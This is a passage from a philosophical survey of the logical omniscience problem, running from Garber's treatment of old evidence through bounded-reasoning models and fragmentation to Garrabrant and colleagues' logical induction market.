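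One option was to let scientists be incoherent and become more coherent as they learn. On discovering that H implies E, a scientist would set the credence in E given H to 1 and adjust the rest to fit. Garber rejected this because some ways of adjusting the rest raise the credence in H and others lower it. The proposal also fails in the case that needs explaining, because Einstein was certain of E, so his credence in E given H was already 1 and there was nothing to adjust.

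Garber instead treated "H implies E" as a sentence with its own credence, on which a scientist can conditionalize. He compared Bayesian theory to a hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the sentences that matter to the problem at hand. The calculator handles "H implies E" as a single unit with no internal structure, so it allows states in which the sentence is true and states in which it is false. Coherence then no longer forces the credence to be 0 or 1. To give the sentence some of its ordinary meaning, Garber added a condition:

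Pr(H and E and "H implies E") = Pr(H and "H implies E")

An agent that meets this condition gives no credence to states in which H is true and implies E but E is false. Garber proved that an agent can meet the condition for every pair of sentences and still be uncertain about almost every implication. The exception is that it must give credence 0 to any claim that a tautology (a sentence true in every row of its truth table) implies a contradiction.

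The next table applies the method to two sets of invented credences for a scientist who is certain of E.

| H | "H implies E" | Scientist 1 | Scientist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| true | false | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| false | true | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| false | false | 0.62 | 0.53 |

Both scientists start with a credence of 0.20 in H and 0.30 in "H implies E". When they learn that H implies E, scientist 1's credence in H rises to 0.12/0.30, or 0.40, while scientist 2's falls to 0.10. Both scientists meet Garber's condition, so Garber has shown how old evidence can support a new theory, but not that it must.

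The philosopher Ellery Eells thought the general idea was sound, since a scientist who is not omniscient does learn something new on discovering a logical relation. But he objected that it explains only the rise in confidence when the scientist makes the discovery, and leaves out the lasting relation between theory and evidence. Once Einstein had done the calculation, he was certain of both E and the implication, so neither could raise his credence further, yet Mercury's orbit was still evidence for his theory. Garber had set this problem aside, hoping to solve it by asking how much E would have raised the credence if nobody had known E. Theories designed to fit a known fact are another difficulty, because the scientist knows from the start that such a theory implies the fact and so has nothing to discover. Garber accepts that the fact then adds nothing to the theory's credibility.

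Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that no approach of this kind can solve the problem of old evidence and that classical Bayesian theory already has a straightforward answer to it. Others have tried to extend Garber's method to theories that explain the evidence without strictly implying it, but *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that these extensions are either unsound or poorly motivated. Most of these disputes are about what makes something evidence, so someone can reject Garber's account of Mercury and still agree that a person may have a credence in an implication and revise it after doing the calculation.

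### How much omniscience remains

Garber's agent must still be certain of every tautology built from the sentences in the calculator. This means checking eight rows of a truth table for three sentences, but it is impractical for 100, and deciding whether a formula is a tautology is as hard as 3-SAT. The calculator is therefore realistic only for small problems.

Whether Personal Probabilism requires less depends on what it takes to rule out a world. One of Pettigrew's examples is Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, where the arrow means "if ... then". He thinks that a student who understands the formula and has just learned about truth tables may reasonably be unsure whether it is always true. But suppose that understanding the arrow means ruling out every world that violates its truth table. Then a student who understands all three arrows in the formula has only four worlds left, one for each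 combination of truth values for p and q, and the formula is true in all of them. Personal Probabilism would then require the student to be certain of the formula before filling in a single row of its truth table.

Pettigrew answers a similar worry by denying that anyone could, without realizing it, rule out every world in which a sentence is false. This answer works if people rule out worlds one at a time, by doing the relevant reasoning, but not if knowing a general rule is enough to rule out every world that breaks it. Kelly never connects the bear cub with danger, so the same question arises about whether she has ruled out worlds in which the cub is close and she is safe. Pettigrew leaves open how reasoning rules out worlds, as Bayesians usually leave open how perception does.

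Gaifman gave a more specific account in 2004. His local probabilities apply to a limited set of sentences, and they have to respect a logical relation only if someone could prove it using only sentences in that set. The walker's set might contain "7614829 is prime" and statements about whether 2, 3 and 5 divide it. No proof within this set shows that the number is composite, so a credence of 0.24 is allowed. If the walker adds the sentences needed to multiply 271 by 28099, the credence has to fall to 0. Credences therefore depend on which sentences a person is working with, and Gaifman accepts that they shift with context. Pettigrew doubts that all of a person's logical reasoning at a given time takes place within one restricted language.

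### Whether any requirements are left

In *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Dogramaci (2018) considers a proposal by the philosopher Robbie Williams and asks what an agent could do wrong if it may treat impossible worlds as possible. Williams wanted to allow for reasonable doubts about logic itself, such as doubts about whether "P or not P" holds for paradoxical sentences, so he required coherence only over the worlds that might be actual according to the agent.

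Dogramaci argues that nobody could clearly violate this requirement. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of rain tomorrow, a 50% chance of snow, and a 75% chance of one or the other. If they believed it couldn't both rain and snow, these credences would be incoherent. But we can always suppose they think it might do both, and Dogramaci holds that it is never correct to call someone irrational when such a harmless explanation is available. Similarly, a student who follows a proof and is certain of its premises can blamelessly doubt the conclusion, because for this student the conclusion might be false. In reply, Williams suggested to Dogramaci that the logic a person accepts could limit what is possible for them, whatever they say at a given moment. But anyone who accepts classical logic and the axioms of arithmetic would then have to be confident of Fermat's Last Theorem, so the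 original problem would return.

Pettigrew, who takes the worry to apply to Personal Probabilism as well, calls it a fallacy. Even if there is no sentence that everyone must be certain of, it doesn't follow that someone need not be certain of anything. The logic is correct, but Dogramaci's point was about interpretation, that an apparent violation can always be explained away. Pettigrew's other answer addresses that point better. He has taught logic for years and has proved many times that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p". If some lapse left him with a credence of 0.5 in it, he would be irrational, because he ruled out the alternatives long ago. This answer requires a fact about what he has ruled out that does not depend on his present credences, and a record of the proofs he has worked through seems a good candidate.

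Dogramaci prefers to start from Hacking's knowledge-based rules and changes them in two ways. First, they apply to what a person is in a position to know, so nobody can escape them by refusing to believe what they have just proved. Second, they apply only to questions the person is considering or ought to consider. This second condition comes from Gilbert Harman, who warned against cluttering the mind with trivial consequences such as "birds fly or the moon is cheese". It also explains why Kelly is at fault, since she ought to care whether she is in danger and the conclusion takes only one step. Dogramaci also uses it against the comparison between ideal reasoning and ideal chess, because a chess player has to move when their turn comes, while a thinker can leave a question alone.

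Dogramaci also thinks that the basic rules should be about reasoning over time, whereas the axioms of probability describe credences at a single moment. Here are two of his rules, slightly simplified:

- If you are considering p together with evidence that puts you in a position to know it, adopt credence 1 in p on the basis of that evidence.
- If you are considering p and q, can know that p is not true without q, and are less confident of q than of p, then raise your credence in q or lower your credence in p on the basis of that knowledge.

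The words "on the basis of" matter because someone might arrive at fitting credences through luck or bizarre reasoning. The rules do not require the walker to be certain that 7614829 is composite, because someone who hasn't found a factor is not in a position to know it. But the rules do not fully explain when someone is in a position to know something. Dogramaci assumes that simple deductions, but not remote ones, put someone in that position, and suggests that a full definition of a simple deduction might just list familiar rules of inference.

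### When thinking pays

None of these rules gives anyone a reason to do more logic. A person who never reasons will rule out very little, so coherence will require very little of them. Hacking answered both this objection and Savage's question about the cost of thinking by treating a calculation like an experiment. Someone who has to name a remote digit of π has ten personally possible worlds, one for each digit. If the worlds have equal weight and the prize is $10, a guess is worth $1, so the calculation can be worth up to $9 under the theory, which matches common sense.

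The general result is a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. Suppose you have to choose between several options tomorrow and can learn something relevant today without giving anything up. Whatever you learn, you can still choose the option you would have chosen anyway, and you may find a better one. If you plan to conditionalize on what you learn and then choose the option with the highest expected value, you can't expect to do worse by learning. If learning takes time, money or effort, it is worthwhile when the expected improvement outweighs them. A similar theorem shows that anyone who plans to conditionalize expects their accuracy, as measured by the Brier score, to improve or stay the same.

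Suppose the walker has a credence of 0.24 that the license plate number is prime. A bet that wins $10 if it is prime and loses $1 if it is composite is then worth 0.24 × $10 − 0.76 × $1 = $1.64. If the walker could learn the answer before deciding, they would take the bet only if the number was prime, so the opportunity would be worth 0.24 × $10 = $2.40. The full answer is therefore worth at most 76 cents to the walker, who might need 399 more divisions to get it.

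A single division can be worth doing even if the full search is not. If the walker finds a factor, they will decline the bet and save $1. When no smaller prime has divided the number, the chance that a prime p divides it is about 1/p. Dividing by 7 is therefore worth about 14 cents, by 11 about 9 cents, by 19 about 5.3 cents and by 23 about 4.3 cents. A walker who would pay 5 cents to avoid a division should continue up to 19 and then take the bet. They would lose $1, because the smallest factor is 271, but they would have thought for the right amount of time.

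Pettigrew uses Good's theorem to explain when ignorance of logic is irrational. A logic teacher who is unsure of a basic law has little excuse, since checking it would take a few seconds, while a beginner might need an hour and have better things to do. To be rational, an agent that could reason without spending time or effort would have to be logically omniscient. It would not have to know every fact about the world, because observation would still take time and effort. Smithies defends the same contrast between logic and observation, but Pettigrew derives it from the time and effort each takes. If observation also took no time or effort, his argument would require the agent to make observations too.

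The theorem implies a weaker duty to reason for people who have worked out very little. Their credences may fit many weightings of the worlds that are possible for them, and Pettigrew says that they must do a piece of reasoning only if its benefit outweighs its burden on every such weighting. The student who had a credence of 1/2 in A, B and C could fit those credences to a weighting on which learning to read C would change nothing. On that weighting, the lesson is worth nothing, so the student need not take it, however small the burden.

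Estimating the value of a calculation also takes thought. The walker can do it easily, because 1/p is a good estimate of the chance that the next division will find a factor, but a mathematician deciding whether to spend a year on a conjecture has no comparable estimate. Good used the term "type II rationality" for the policy of maximizing expected value after deducting for the time and effort of thinking. Theories of bounded optimality later addressed how a limited machine could follow this policy.

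### What a credence in a mathematical claim expresses

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, revisit Savage's challenge through a game that de Finetti used to define coherence. You announce a price for an unknown quantity, and an opponent may then buy from you or sell to you at that price. Suppose the quantity is the sixth decimal digit of π, in dollars. If you think all ten digits are equally likely, you will announce $4.50, the average. The digit is 2, so the opponent sells to you at $4.50 and makes a guaranteed profit of $2.50. The only coherent price for a mathematical constant is its actual value.

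Seidenfeld and colleagues identify two existing ways of answering Savage. One is to stop requiring that credences cover all the logical combinations of the sentences they apply to, much as Gaifman does with his limited sets of sentences. On that approach, the walker's 0.24 reflects what the walker had worked out before stopping, and it is safe from criticism only as long as the set leaves out the sentences that would show it to be incoherent.

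The other way comes from Good, who imagined a statistician with an assistant, the "Statistician's Stooge", who hides part of the data. In the walker's case, the stooge would hide the plate and report only that it bears a seven-digit number of roughly a certain size, not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A credence of 0.24 that this number is prime is coherent, because about 24% of such numbers are prime. But that credence is about a number drawn from a large group. To apply it to 7614829, the walker has to ignore the digits on the plate, which violates the principle that people should use all their evidence.

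Seidenfeld and colleagues propose a third approach. They accept that uncertainty about mathematics is incoherent and use the rate of incoherence, the size of the sure loss relative to the stakes, as a guide. Anyone can calculate this rate for a pair of credences in A and not-A by adding them, but calculating it for the walker's credence in "prime" requires knowing that the number is composite. The rate also rises with each prime that fails to divide the number and falls to zero only when the walker reaches 271.

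## Requiring only the inferences within reach

If coherence applies only to what a person has worked out, someone who works out nothing can easily be coherent. Other standards require people to draw the conclusions within their reach, but not the rest. Kelly should have connected the bear cub with danger, but nobody could expect the walker to find the factor 271. Anyone who proposes such a standard has to say where a person's reach ends and why people must draw the conclusions within it.

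### What it takes to have beliefs

*Minimal Rationality* (Cherniak 1981) starts from how we predict what other people will do. In its example, Sherlock Holmes has Watson throw a smoke bomb and shout "fire" so that an opponent will run to a hidden photograph and reveal where it is. Holmes assumes that the opponent wants to keep the photograph, believes that fire would destroy it, and will act accordingly. Cherniak asks how much logical ability a person must have for such predictions to work.

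If people could have beliefs without making any inferences, and believed exactly what they would assent to, someone could believe that it is raining, that the dam will break if it rains, and that they will drown if the dam breaks, and still never see any reason to leave. We could predict nothing people did from their beliefs. But if having beliefs required people to draw every conclusion that would help them get what they want, nobody would have any. When Cherniak wrote, many people had wanted all their lives to know whether Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) follows from the axioms of arithmetic. They had failed to find out, but they still believed the axioms.

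Cherniak arrives by elimination at the minimal inference condition, which requires an agent to make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that are apparently appropriate. An inference is apparently appropriate if, according to the agent's beliefs, it would help satisfy the agent's desires. The agent must also avoid enough inappropriate actions, because someone who behaved at random would eventually do something that fitted any set of beliefs.

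This condition determines who has beliefs, and a forgetful person who misses an obvious conclusion still has them. For good reasoning, Cherniak sets a higher standard, which is to make all and only the inferences that are sound, feasible and apparently useful. Usefulness matters because there is no end to the easy inferences one could make. From "it is raining" one can deduce "it is raining and it is raining", and continue this way for a lifetime. A good reasoner therefore leaves most sound and feasible inferences unmade.

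The argument from prediction supports only the lower standard. Someone who made half of the easy, useful inferences would be predictable enough to have beliefs. The higher standard also relies on the principle that people ought to do only what they can. Smithies does not accept this principle and judges people by an ideal beyond their reach.

### Ways to measure reach

Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, measure reach by counting steps. They fix a set of inference rules and a number n, and say that some premises n-entail a conclusion if at most n applications of the rules lead from one to the other. Suppose the only rule is modus ponens, which leads from "p" and "if p then q" to "q". An agent who can take two steps is certain of three things:

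- If it rains, the dam will break.
- If the dam breaks, the valley will flood.
- If the valley floods, the bridge will close.

Her credence that it is raining is 0.7. The model represents her state of mind with two worlds, each a list of sentences. One has weight 0.7 and contains "it is raining" and the three conditionals. The other has weight 0.3 and contains "it is not raining" and the same conditionals. Her credence in a sentence is the total weight of the worlds that contain it, and each step of reasoning adds a sentence to the first world.

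| Steps taken | "The dam will break" | "The valley will flood" | "The bridge will close" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A credence of 0 here means that she has not reached the sentence. She doesn't reject it, since her credence that the bridge will stay open is also 0. The conclusion that the bridge will be closed is three steps of reasoning away and she stops after two, so by this standard she makes no mistake if she plans to drive across. Skipper and Bjerring prove more generally that if A n-entails B, then some course of reasoning of at most n steps would make such an agent at least as confident of B as she was of A.

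The limit applies to a single stretch of reasoning. If the agent rests and starts again from the flood, she reaches the bridge in one more step. The number n limits how many steps away each conclusion can be, but not how many conclusions she draws, so in this model an agent limited to two steps may draw every two-step conclusion at once. A realistic model would also need to limit the total number of steps.

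Steps also differ in difficulty, and in 2019 the logicians Solaki, Berto and Smets proposed a model that accounts for this. In *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* (2025), Onofri describes the model's agents as having limited time, memory and computing power, and says experiments are needed to find out how much of each a rule uses. Suppose a step of modus ponens uses 1 unit, and a step from "if p then q" and "not q" to "not p" uses 2. With 3 units, the agent could reason from the rain to the closed bridge. If she instead saw that the bridge was open, she could conclude that the valley had not flooded, but she could not go on to rule out the rain.

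Another measure is the number of times a reasoner has to consider separate cases. Chen, Saffidine and Schwering (2018), in *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning*, study a logic that sorts beliefs into levels on this basis. Suppose a reasoner knows that Sally's father is either Frank or Fred, and that whichever of them is her father is rich. At level 1 it may consider one set of cases, so it can work out that Frank is rich if he is the father, that Fred is rich if he is, and therefore that one of the two is rich. At level 0 it may not consider cases, but it can apply known conditionals to known facts any number of times. If it knows that it is raining, it can therefore conclude that the bridge is closed, and could do so even if the chain had a thousand links. Different conclusions are close on the two measures, so how close a conclusion is depends partly on the measure used.

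For any fixed level, a program can determine in polynomial time what a reasoner believes at that level. When the level is part of the question, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It then seems harder than determining whether the conclusion follows at all. A reasoner allowed only a few case splits has to choose them well, which makes the problem hard. Chen and colleagues give an example in which two splits are enough if the reasoner starts with the right question but not if it starts with another. Schwering's experiments with Sudoku and Minesweeper suggest that low levels are still enough for some everyday problems.

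Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that the study of how much time, memory and randomness problems require offers a new perspective on logical omniscience. One way to apply this idea is to count the answers to a kind of question as within people's reach if they have an efficient (polynomial-time) method for finding them. This standard handles chains of reasoning better than a limit of two steps does. Running one polynomial-time method on the output of another still takes polynomial time, so any fixed number of efficient steps is also efficient. But the whole chain may not be efficient if the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. For example, doubling the length of a text once is easy, but doubling it n times makes the text 2ⁿ times as long.

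However, efficiency is only a rough test of which inferences people can make. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient, although nobody could use it. Efficiency is also a property of methods for whole families of questions, so the existence of efficient primality tests doesn't mean that someone out for a walk can work out whether the number on a particular license plate is prime.

### How small steps add up to omniscience

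The worlds in the dam example are impossible. One of them contains the rain and all three conditionals but not the closed bridge. The logician Jaakko Hintikka proposed in 1975 that models of belief should include worlds that look possible but are not, and some of Hacking's personally possible worlds are like this. Anyone who builds such a model has to decide which impossible worlds to include.

A model that admits every impossible world requires no logical competence of an agent. In some of these worlds, "it is sunny and windy" is true but "it is sunny" is not, so the model allows an agent to be more confident of the first than of the second.

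The natural remedy of excluding trivially impossible worlds, such as those that violate a single step of modus ponens, also excludes all the other impossible worlds and makes the agent omniscient again. Any world in which it is raining and the three conditionals are true, but the bridge does not close, violates modus ponens at one of the three links. It does so at the first if the dam does not break, at the second if the dam breaks but the valley stays dry, and at the third if the dam breaks and the valley floods. The same is true for a proof of any length, since a world where the premises are true but the conclusion is not must violate at least one of the proof's small steps.

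Elga and Rayo's *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021) gives a version of the argument without worlds. Suppose an agent is never less confident of a sentence than of one that obviously entails it. If each line of a proof obviously entails the next, then Cr(A₁) ≤ Cr(A₂) ≤ ... ≤ Cr(Aₙ), where Cr(A) is the agent's credence in A. So the agent is at least as confident of the last line as of the first, however hard it is to see the connection. One could instead let the worlds follow a weaker logic, such as intuitionistic logic, in which not every sentence of the form "p or not p" is valid. Skipper and Bjerring object that the agent would then be omniscient about the weaker logic, which is no more realistic than being omniscient about classical logic.

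Skipper and Bjerring accept the argument about small steps. They admit every impossible world and judge an agent's competence by the inferences she can make next. An agent may be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny, but she is one step away from correcting this. The drawback is that, on their model, nothing is wrong with her credences before she takes that step. Elga and Rayo think that anyone who understands "and" is already irrational to have such credences.

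The philosophers Francesco Berto and Mark Jago raise a related worry that Skipper and Bjerring's framework shows what agents can infer but not what they should. Skipper and Bjerring repeat Harman's warning about clutter, and add that a formal theory need not specify which inferences people should make, just as it doesn't specify which evidence they should collect. Their framework is therefore incomplete as a standard of good reasoning, but Cherniak's requirement that inferences be useful could fill the gap.

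### Watson and the note

Elga and Rayo instead deny that a person has only one set of credences. They introduce the problem with a story in which Professor Moriarty gives Watson a logic problem that takes experts hours, and will explode a bomb unless Watson answers correctly by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson learns that Moriarty has left the answer on a note, which Watson could read with a tiny bit of effort. It is plainly reasonable for him to look.

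Standard Bayesian decision theory cannot explain why Watson should look at the note. As with Savage's digit of π, a coherent Watson is already certain of the answer, so he would learn nothing from the note. Suppose that survival is worth 100 and the effort of looking subtracts 1. A coherent Watson expects 100 if he answers at once and 99 if he looks, so under the theory he should not look. If the real Watson finds ten answers equally likely, he expects 10 from guessing and 99 from looking.

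Elga and Rayo build on David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker's idea that people can use a piece of information in some situations and not in others. For example, someone trying to complete an English word that ends in MT may be stuck even though he knows the word "dreamt" and would immediately say yes if asked whether it ends in MT. Elga and Rayo describe such a person with an access table. Each row gives a type of situation and the credences that guide the person in it. The credences in each row are coherent, and the person should choose the option with the highest expected value according to the row for the present situation.

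The table lets Elga and Rayo require people to be logically competent without requiring them to be omniscient. In each situation, the person must recognize the obvious logical relations among the sentences they are attending to. Every step of a long proof may be somewhere in the table, but no single row has to contain them all. Elga and Rayo use this feature to explain how Gottlob Frege could understand the logical system he had invented and still not notice that it was inconsistent. The instance of his axiom that produces the contradiction became available to him only when Bertrand Russell's letter drew his attention to it.

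Thinking changes the table. Suppose Moriarty's associate offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where S means that it is sunny, W that it is windy, ¬ "not" and ∨ "or":

((S & ¬W) ∨ S) & (¬(W & S) & ((S & W) ∨ W))

At first Watson thinks the sentence might well be true. If his credence in it is 0.2, the bet is worth £15 to him. He then considers its parts one at a time. "(S & ¬W) ∨ S" is true exactly when S is, and "(S & W) ∨ W" is true exactly when W is. But "¬(W & S)" rules out both being true, so the whole sentence is a contradiction and he declines the bet. In the model, each thing he notices is added to every row of his table.

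Elga and Rayo, like Hacking, treat the choice of what to think about next as an ordinary decision. Watson can't work out the value of every thought before having it, since each calculation would require another. Cherniak, who noticed the same regress, suggests that learned habits and natural selection determine much of what we think about next.

Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, argue that dividing the mind in this way does not solve the problem. Onofri adapts one of their arguments. Suppose it is obvious to someone that formula A entails formula B and that B entails formula C, but she cannot see that A entails C. In the row for a situation where she can use both obvious facts, the credences are coherent, so they already include the fact that A entails C. The argument about small steps therefore applies again within a single row.

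Defenders of fragmentation could put the two obvious facts in different rows, but people can easily keep two simple facts in mind together. The philosopher Zeynep Soysal makes a similar point about chess. A player can have all the rules and the whole position in mind for the single task of winning the game and still not see what follows, so it is ad hoc to call every such failure a case of fragmentation.

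### Information that a mind cannot yet use

Onofri proposes to explain these failures by how a mind processes its representations, without dividing the mind into fragments. He begins with a machine that Stalnaker described, in which one component detects whether a first number is odd and another does the same for a second number. Together they contain enough information to determine whether the sum is odd, but the machine cannot act on that information until someone adds a third component that compares the other two.

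Onofri then describes a machine that tests whether one formula entails another by applying a rule of inference until its time runs out. It can get from one formula to a second, and from the second to a third, but may not have time to get from the first to the third. This matches the person in Bjerring and Tang's case, and the machine needs only one state of mind. It resembles Skipper and Bjerring's agent, except that its limit is time rather than a number of steps. To apply the idea to people, researchers would have to find out how human minds process representations. Onofri mentions two attempts to do this, the model in which different rules use different amounts of cognitive resources and the account of human memory in Cherniak's 1986 book.

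Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, a 2026 blog post, also holds that the problem is one of access. In Schwarz's example, Schwarz makes a chess move that allows checkmate in two. Someone could explain the mistake by pointing out that the opponent can move a bishop, that this leaves two possible replies, and that both lose. Schwarz already knew each of these facts. A model with impossible worlds has to represent Schwarz as giving some credence to a world in which the move was safe, but it is hard to say what that world would be like. Perhaps the bishop cannot move in that world, or perhaps its move is no threat, but Schwarz believed neither. Fragmentation explains the mistake better, as a failure to put the facts together. But people can typically combine two or three facts and fail with seven or eight, and Schwarz knows of no fragmentation model that explains this.

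Schwarz wants a theory of how agents store information and retrieve it in the form they need. Retrieval can fail because the agent has indexed the information badly or because converting it into another form is too hard. Ideally, the theory would not depend on the details of any one kind of mind, but Schwarz is not sure this is possible. If it isn't, there may also be no simple general rule for which conclusions are within an agent's reach.

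### Who sets the threshold

In 1971, the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked how to choose a minimum standard short of perfection. Cherniak answers that the choice should depend on the psychology of the particular person. People who have in mind both that their trumpet playing angers the landlord and that they are playing now should infer that they are angering the landlord. If one of the two beliefs is only stored in memory, the inference is harder and missing it is a lesser failure. On this account, how badly Kelly reasoned depends on whether she had both of her beliefs about bears in mind.

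This answer works well for predicting what people will do, but less well for criticizing them. Someone who has never practised logic finds more inferences difficult, so the standard requires fewer inferences of them, and carelessness could lower the standard in the same way. Carr's observation that we excuse poor memory but not prejudice applies here too, because we can learn from psychology what a person finds hard, but not which difficulties are excuses.

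Anyone using the formal models has to choose the threshold. Skipper and Bjerring do not specify n or the rules, and Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, treat the choice among four ways of modelling limited knowledge as a practical question. Elga and Rayo expect different discussions to call for different standards of what is obvious. Even their own simple standard can be too strict, as shown by an example they credit to Dogramaci. A poker player thinks the next card has a 4/52 chance of being an ace, 13/52 of being a heart and 1/52 of being both. If she is attending to "ace" and "heart", their rule requires her to have a credence of exactly 16/52 in "ace or heart", although we would often excuse her for not doing the sum.

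De Benedetto and Marra (2024), in *Logical norms as defeasible obligations*, reject logical norms with a built-in threshold. Some philosophers have proposed rules such as "if A entails B and you are considering B, then believing A gives you a reason to believe B". De Benedetto and Marra object that an inference is just as valid when nobody is considering its conclusion, and that a mere reason is too weak for easy cases, where people are obliged to draw the conclusion. They prefer to separate the demands of logic from questions of feasibility. On their view, logic obliges us to believe whatever follows from our beliefs, while other norms oblige us to save time, effort, attention and memory, and to protect our core beliefs from unnecessary revision. When these norms conflict, what a person ought to do overall depends on which prevails.

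On this view, "ought implies can" applies only to what someone ought to believe overall. If the walker accepts the axioms of arithmetic, he has a logical obligation to believe that 7614829 is composite, but the time and effort required outweigh it. He therefore does nothing wrong overall when he fails to meet that obligation.

De Benedetto and Marra apply the view to the preface paradox, in which an author believes every sentence in a book and also believes that the book contains a mistake. They say that an author who writes three easy sentences ought to believe that all of them are true, but one who writes a thousand need not, because nobody can attend to a conjunction that long. But limited attention does not seem to be the main reason for doubt. If each of a thousand sentences independently has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is about 0.004%, so even a reasoner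 with unlimited attention should doubt that they are. De Benedetto and Marra acknowledge that other philosophers treat the paradox as a question about evidence.

They also leave open how the norms combine. Without weights, a person who stops thinking early can always claim that saving time mattered more than logic. The walker's decision to stop dividing after 19 was easier to assess because the benefit and effort of another division were both measured in cents.

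## Logical induction: beliefs that no efficient betting strategy can exploit

The weaker standards so far barely constrain the credence to give a sentence that nobody has proved or refuted. Hacking's rules allow the walker any credence in "prime", as long as the credences in "prime" and "composite" add up to 1. A limit on the number of steps determines only which conclusions the walker should have drawn. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, does constrain such credences. It keeps the idea of a Dutch book but limits what the bookie can compute. It also applies to a whole history of credences rather than a single day's, and requires that no efficient betting strategy could make unlimited profits from them.

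### A market in mathematical sentences

The theory divides time into days. A deductive process publishes proved sentences, and D_n is the finite set it has published by day n. It never withdraws a sentence, so each day's set contains the one before. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. Another example is a shared database to which mathematicians add machine-checked proofs.

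On each day n, the reasoner publishes its credence P_n(φ) in each sentence φ, which is also the price of a share in φ. If P_n(φ) is 0.75, anyone may buy shares in φ from the reasoner, or sell them to it, at 75 cents each. A share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. Garrabrant and colleagues picture a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day, which the reasoner fills in one column at a time. They call this sequence of price lists a market and require that a program be able to compute it.

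The sentences may be about numbers or about what a program will do, because arithmetic can describe programs. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) gives the example of a program that has to estimate whether another program will cooperate with it before the search for a proof has finished.

A trader is a program that bets against these prices. Each day it produces a rule for how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given the prices up to and including that day's. It must produce the rule for day n in time polynomial in n, so its time limit grows each day, but only moderately. A trader can profit without determining what a sentence means or whether it is true. For example, if φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 50, it can buy the first and sell the second to make 10 cents.

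The rule must also be continuous, meaning that a small enough change in prices produces only a small change in the trade. Without this condition, some sentences would have no safe price. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 50 cents", and suppose a trader could buy χ whenever its price was below 50 cents and sell it otherwise. At 49 cents χ is true, so the trader buys and makes 51 cents. At 50 cents χ is false, so the trader sells and makes 50 cents. The reasoner loses money at every price. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must make no trade at some price in between, and the reasoner can choose that price.

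### What counts as exploitation

The value of a trader's shares depends on which sentences are true, which may not be known yet. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value the shares in every world that the published proofs leave open. Such a world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence, obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and makes every sentence in D_n true, but it may be impossible in other ways. Until the deductive process publishes enough to settle whether 7614829 is prime, it is prime in some of these worlds. These worlds resemble Hacking's personally possible ones, except that they depend on a public record of proofs rather than on what the reasoner has thought through.

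Let T_i be the trader's trade on day i, including the cash it pays or receives, and let W(T_1 + ... + T_n) be the total value of its trades up to day n in world W. The trader exploits the market if the set of numbers

{ W(T_1 + ... + T_n) : n is any day and W is any world consistent with D_n }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, there is a fixed sum that the trader never risks losing more than, and there is no limit to what it might gain. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

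A trader can profit in this sense even from bets that are never settled. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the proof of "A or B" appears, at least one of the two sentences is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least $10 in each. If the prices never changed, the trader could repeat the purchase every day and exploit the market.

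### Betting on theorems before their proofs arrive

Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. The axioms do not prove this in general, but they prove it for each input separately, because a record of the program's run on that input amounts to a proof. Let φ_n be the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Writing φ_n down takes almost no time, but suppose its proof appears only on day n².

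On each day n, a trader buys one share in φ_n if the price is below 90 cents and the trader does not already hold a share in a sentence that is still unproved. The table shows the trader's position if it starts on day 10 and the price is always 80 cents.

| Day | Proof that appears | Purchase | Total value in the worst world | Total value in the best world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | φ_10 | −$0.80 | $0.20 |
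| 100 | φ_10 | φ_100 | −$0.60 | $0.40 |
| 10,000 | φ_100 | φ_10,000 | −$0.40 | $0.60 |
| 100,000,000 | φ_10,000 | φ_100,000,000 | −$0.20 | $0.80 |

The trader never risks more than 80 cents and gains 20 cents with every proof, so it exploits the market. At other prices below 90 cents, it would still gain more than 10 cents each time. In a logical inductor, the price of φ_n on day n can be below 90 cents on only finitely many days, because otherwise the trader would find another bargain after every proof. From some day on, the reasoner must give φ_n a credence of at least 0.9 by day n, although the proof will not appear until day n².

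The same argument works for 99 cents, or for any price below $1, so the credence in φ_n on day n approaches 1. It also works if φ_n is not proved until day 2ⁿ. The trader then waits longer for its money, but its possible gain is still unlimited. However, the continuity condition forbids this trader because it stops buying abruptly at 90 cents. A permitted version buys a whole share at 89 cents or less, nothing at 90 cents or more, and a fraction of a share in between.

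Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received many unproved claims from Srinivasa Ramanujan. In their version, once Hardy verifies enough of the claims, he begins to trust the rest, including those he is far from being able to prove.

### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that satisfies the criterion for any deductive process. It begins with a list that includes every efficient trader. They make this list by pairing every program with every polynomial, which sets the program's time limit. A program that has not produced a valid trading rule when its time runs out makes no trade that day.

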